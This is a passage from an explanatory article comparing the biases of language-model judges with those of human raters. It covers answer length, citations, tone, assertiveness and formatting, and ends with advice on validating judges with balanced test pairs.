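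The human annotators also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, which is a sensible reason to distrust an answer. The judges showed no clear sign of doing this, although their prompt asked them to assess whether citations were used appropriately. The two groups had different evidence, because only the human annotators could open the cited sources.

The researchers also corrupted the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair. Shuffling the words in the titles or changing the publication years lowered the judges' preference for that answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Wrong years in the past lowered it more than years in the future, even though a reference dated in the future is obviously false. The judges respond to the reference list, but this pattern makes it doubtful that they check whether the references are plausible.

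People's preference for length also depended on the dataset. It was the largest effect in the table for ResearchQA but was not significant on SciArena, where Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. Adding an instruction against length bias left at least 97% of each judge's decisions unchanged, which matches the earlier finding that such warnings do little.

### Reversing length for lawyers

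Length influences expert raters too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed answers to 30 realistic legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. When the lawyers compared answers in pairs, they preferred the answer meant to be better 66.9% of the time. The answer meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs.

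To separate the two, the researchers kept the excellent answer and had the model write the weaker one again at a target length of

T = 2w_E − w_B

Here w_E is the number of words in the excellent answer, and w_B is the number in the weaker one before the rewrite. If the excellent answer has 1,400 words and the weaker one has 800, the rewritten weaker answer should have 2,000. The gap is still 600 words, but the weaker answer is now the longer one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 judgments on pairs they had seen before, now with the weaker answer rewritten. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

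The researchers then estimated how much of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even chance came from length. If the reversal changes only the direction of the length effect, length accounts for half the fall, or 13.3 points, and everything else accounts for the remaining 7.0 points of the advantage. Length's share is then about 66%, with a confidence interval from roughly 44% to 94%.

Some of that share may be deserved. A 2,000-word legal memo can cover exceptions that an 800-word memo leaves out, even if the model was instructed to make the longer one merely good. The lawyers also spent a median of only 1.92 minutes per comparison, and a lawyer who can't read two long memos closely in that time may take length as a sign of thoroughness. The participants in the padding test by Bharadwaj and colleagues had shorter questions and had to justify each choice, which may help explain why they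 tended to prefer shorter answers.

On the original pairs, GPT-5.4 preferred the better answer in 59.9% of comparisons. The better answer was nearly always the longer one, so GPT-5.4 chose the longer answer less often than the lawyers did. Yang and colleagues also tried to predict each rater's choices from word count, readability, lists and headings alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored 0.67 for the lawyers, 0.57 for GPT-5.4 and 0.75 for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A strong judge can therefore depend less on these surface features than experts do. Nobody showed the reversed pairs to a judge, so this comparison covers only the original pairs.

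### Other biases of human raters

Voters on Chatbot Arena also favour longer answers. In LMSYS's regression, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the features were rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of otherwise even votes, and an answer with the same lead in lists would win about 51%. When length is left out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rises to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

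Controlling for all four features moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and may not separate style from quality, since showing the reasoning behind an answer can make it both longer and better. LMSYS also cites studies suggesting that people may be biased towards "pretty" and more detailed responses, including *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) by Guiming Hardy Chen and colleagues, which compares people and models directly.

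Tone also affects the votes. In a 2025 analysis, Arena used Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify the tone of the answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. An enthusiastic answer doesn't necessarily flatter the user, but these votes suggest that a preference for warmth isn't unique to models.

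People can miss errors in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) prompted models to sound either cautious or authoritative, had crowd workers mark the errors in each answer, and compared those marks with their own careful check of a subset. The crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, though they contained fewer. Ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with ratings of overall quality, but good answers may also come across as more assertive.

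Crowd workers show a halo effect too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question. Such an answer deserved low marks for relevance, but the workers also judged it less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the question. In a separate set of ratings, false statements lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that factual errors hurt an answer's ratings less than brevity or bad grammar did.

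### Which cues people share with models

The table sorts the cues by how the models' response compares with that of people.

| Relation to human preferences | Cues |
|---|---|
| Shared | Structure in everyday answers; length in many ordinary comparisons |
| Shared but stronger in models | Varied citations on SciArena; probably markdown for most of Soumik's judges |
| Peculiar to models | Flattery in prompted judges; added length in reward models; tolerance of jargon and vagueness |
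| Stronger in people | Length and mismatched references on ResearchQA; possibly an assertive tone |

These groups depend on the model and the task. Length appears in three of them, because people preferred longer answers in legal work but rejected them when a rewrite had only padded a short answer. The third group may also be partly out of date. Lukassen and colleagues found that language-model judges from 2026 penalise padding, which would mean they agree with the participants who preferred the shorter answer.

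An assertive tone is in the last group because Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no errors in the earlier test of confidence bias. But the model only had to choose between two answers, whereas the crowd workers had to find errors in a single text. None of the studies here tests whether the order of the answers affects people's judgments. Self-preference has no direct counterpart among the human raters, since they wrote none of the answers.

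### When agreement with people is not enough

A common way to validate a judge, which Zheng and colleagues used for GPT-4, is to check whether it agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another. The legal data show that a judge could pass this test without reading the answers. A program that always picks the longer answer would match the lawyers' choices about 67% of the time, while two lawyers who compared the same quality levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to the lawyers, who usually saw different versions of the answers, but a program that ignores content should still score well below them.

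Hou and colleagues point out that two judges can agree with people equally often and still have different biases. In their data, Gemma favours long answers and Skywork-Critic does not, which would matter a great deal to anyone using either judge to train a model.

A judge that shares users' preference for lists is right about what they like, which is fine if the aim is to predict which answer they will choose. But its agreement with human raters is misleading if the judge is supposed to apply a guideline that excludes formatting. Raters in most of these studies gave their general preference and had no such guideline, so their votes can't show whether a judge followed one.

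A better validation set would separate the cue from the quality the guideline asks for. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs of egg recipes, the recipe with the correct cooking time also has the numbered list. A judge that looks only for the list scores 80%. If the list is on the correct recipe in just 50 of the pairs, the same judge scores 50%, but a judge that checks the time is unaffected. This test works only if the labels come from the cooking time or from raters who apply the guideline carefully. If the raters also pick the list, balancing the pairs won't expose the judge, because the labels will contain the same error.
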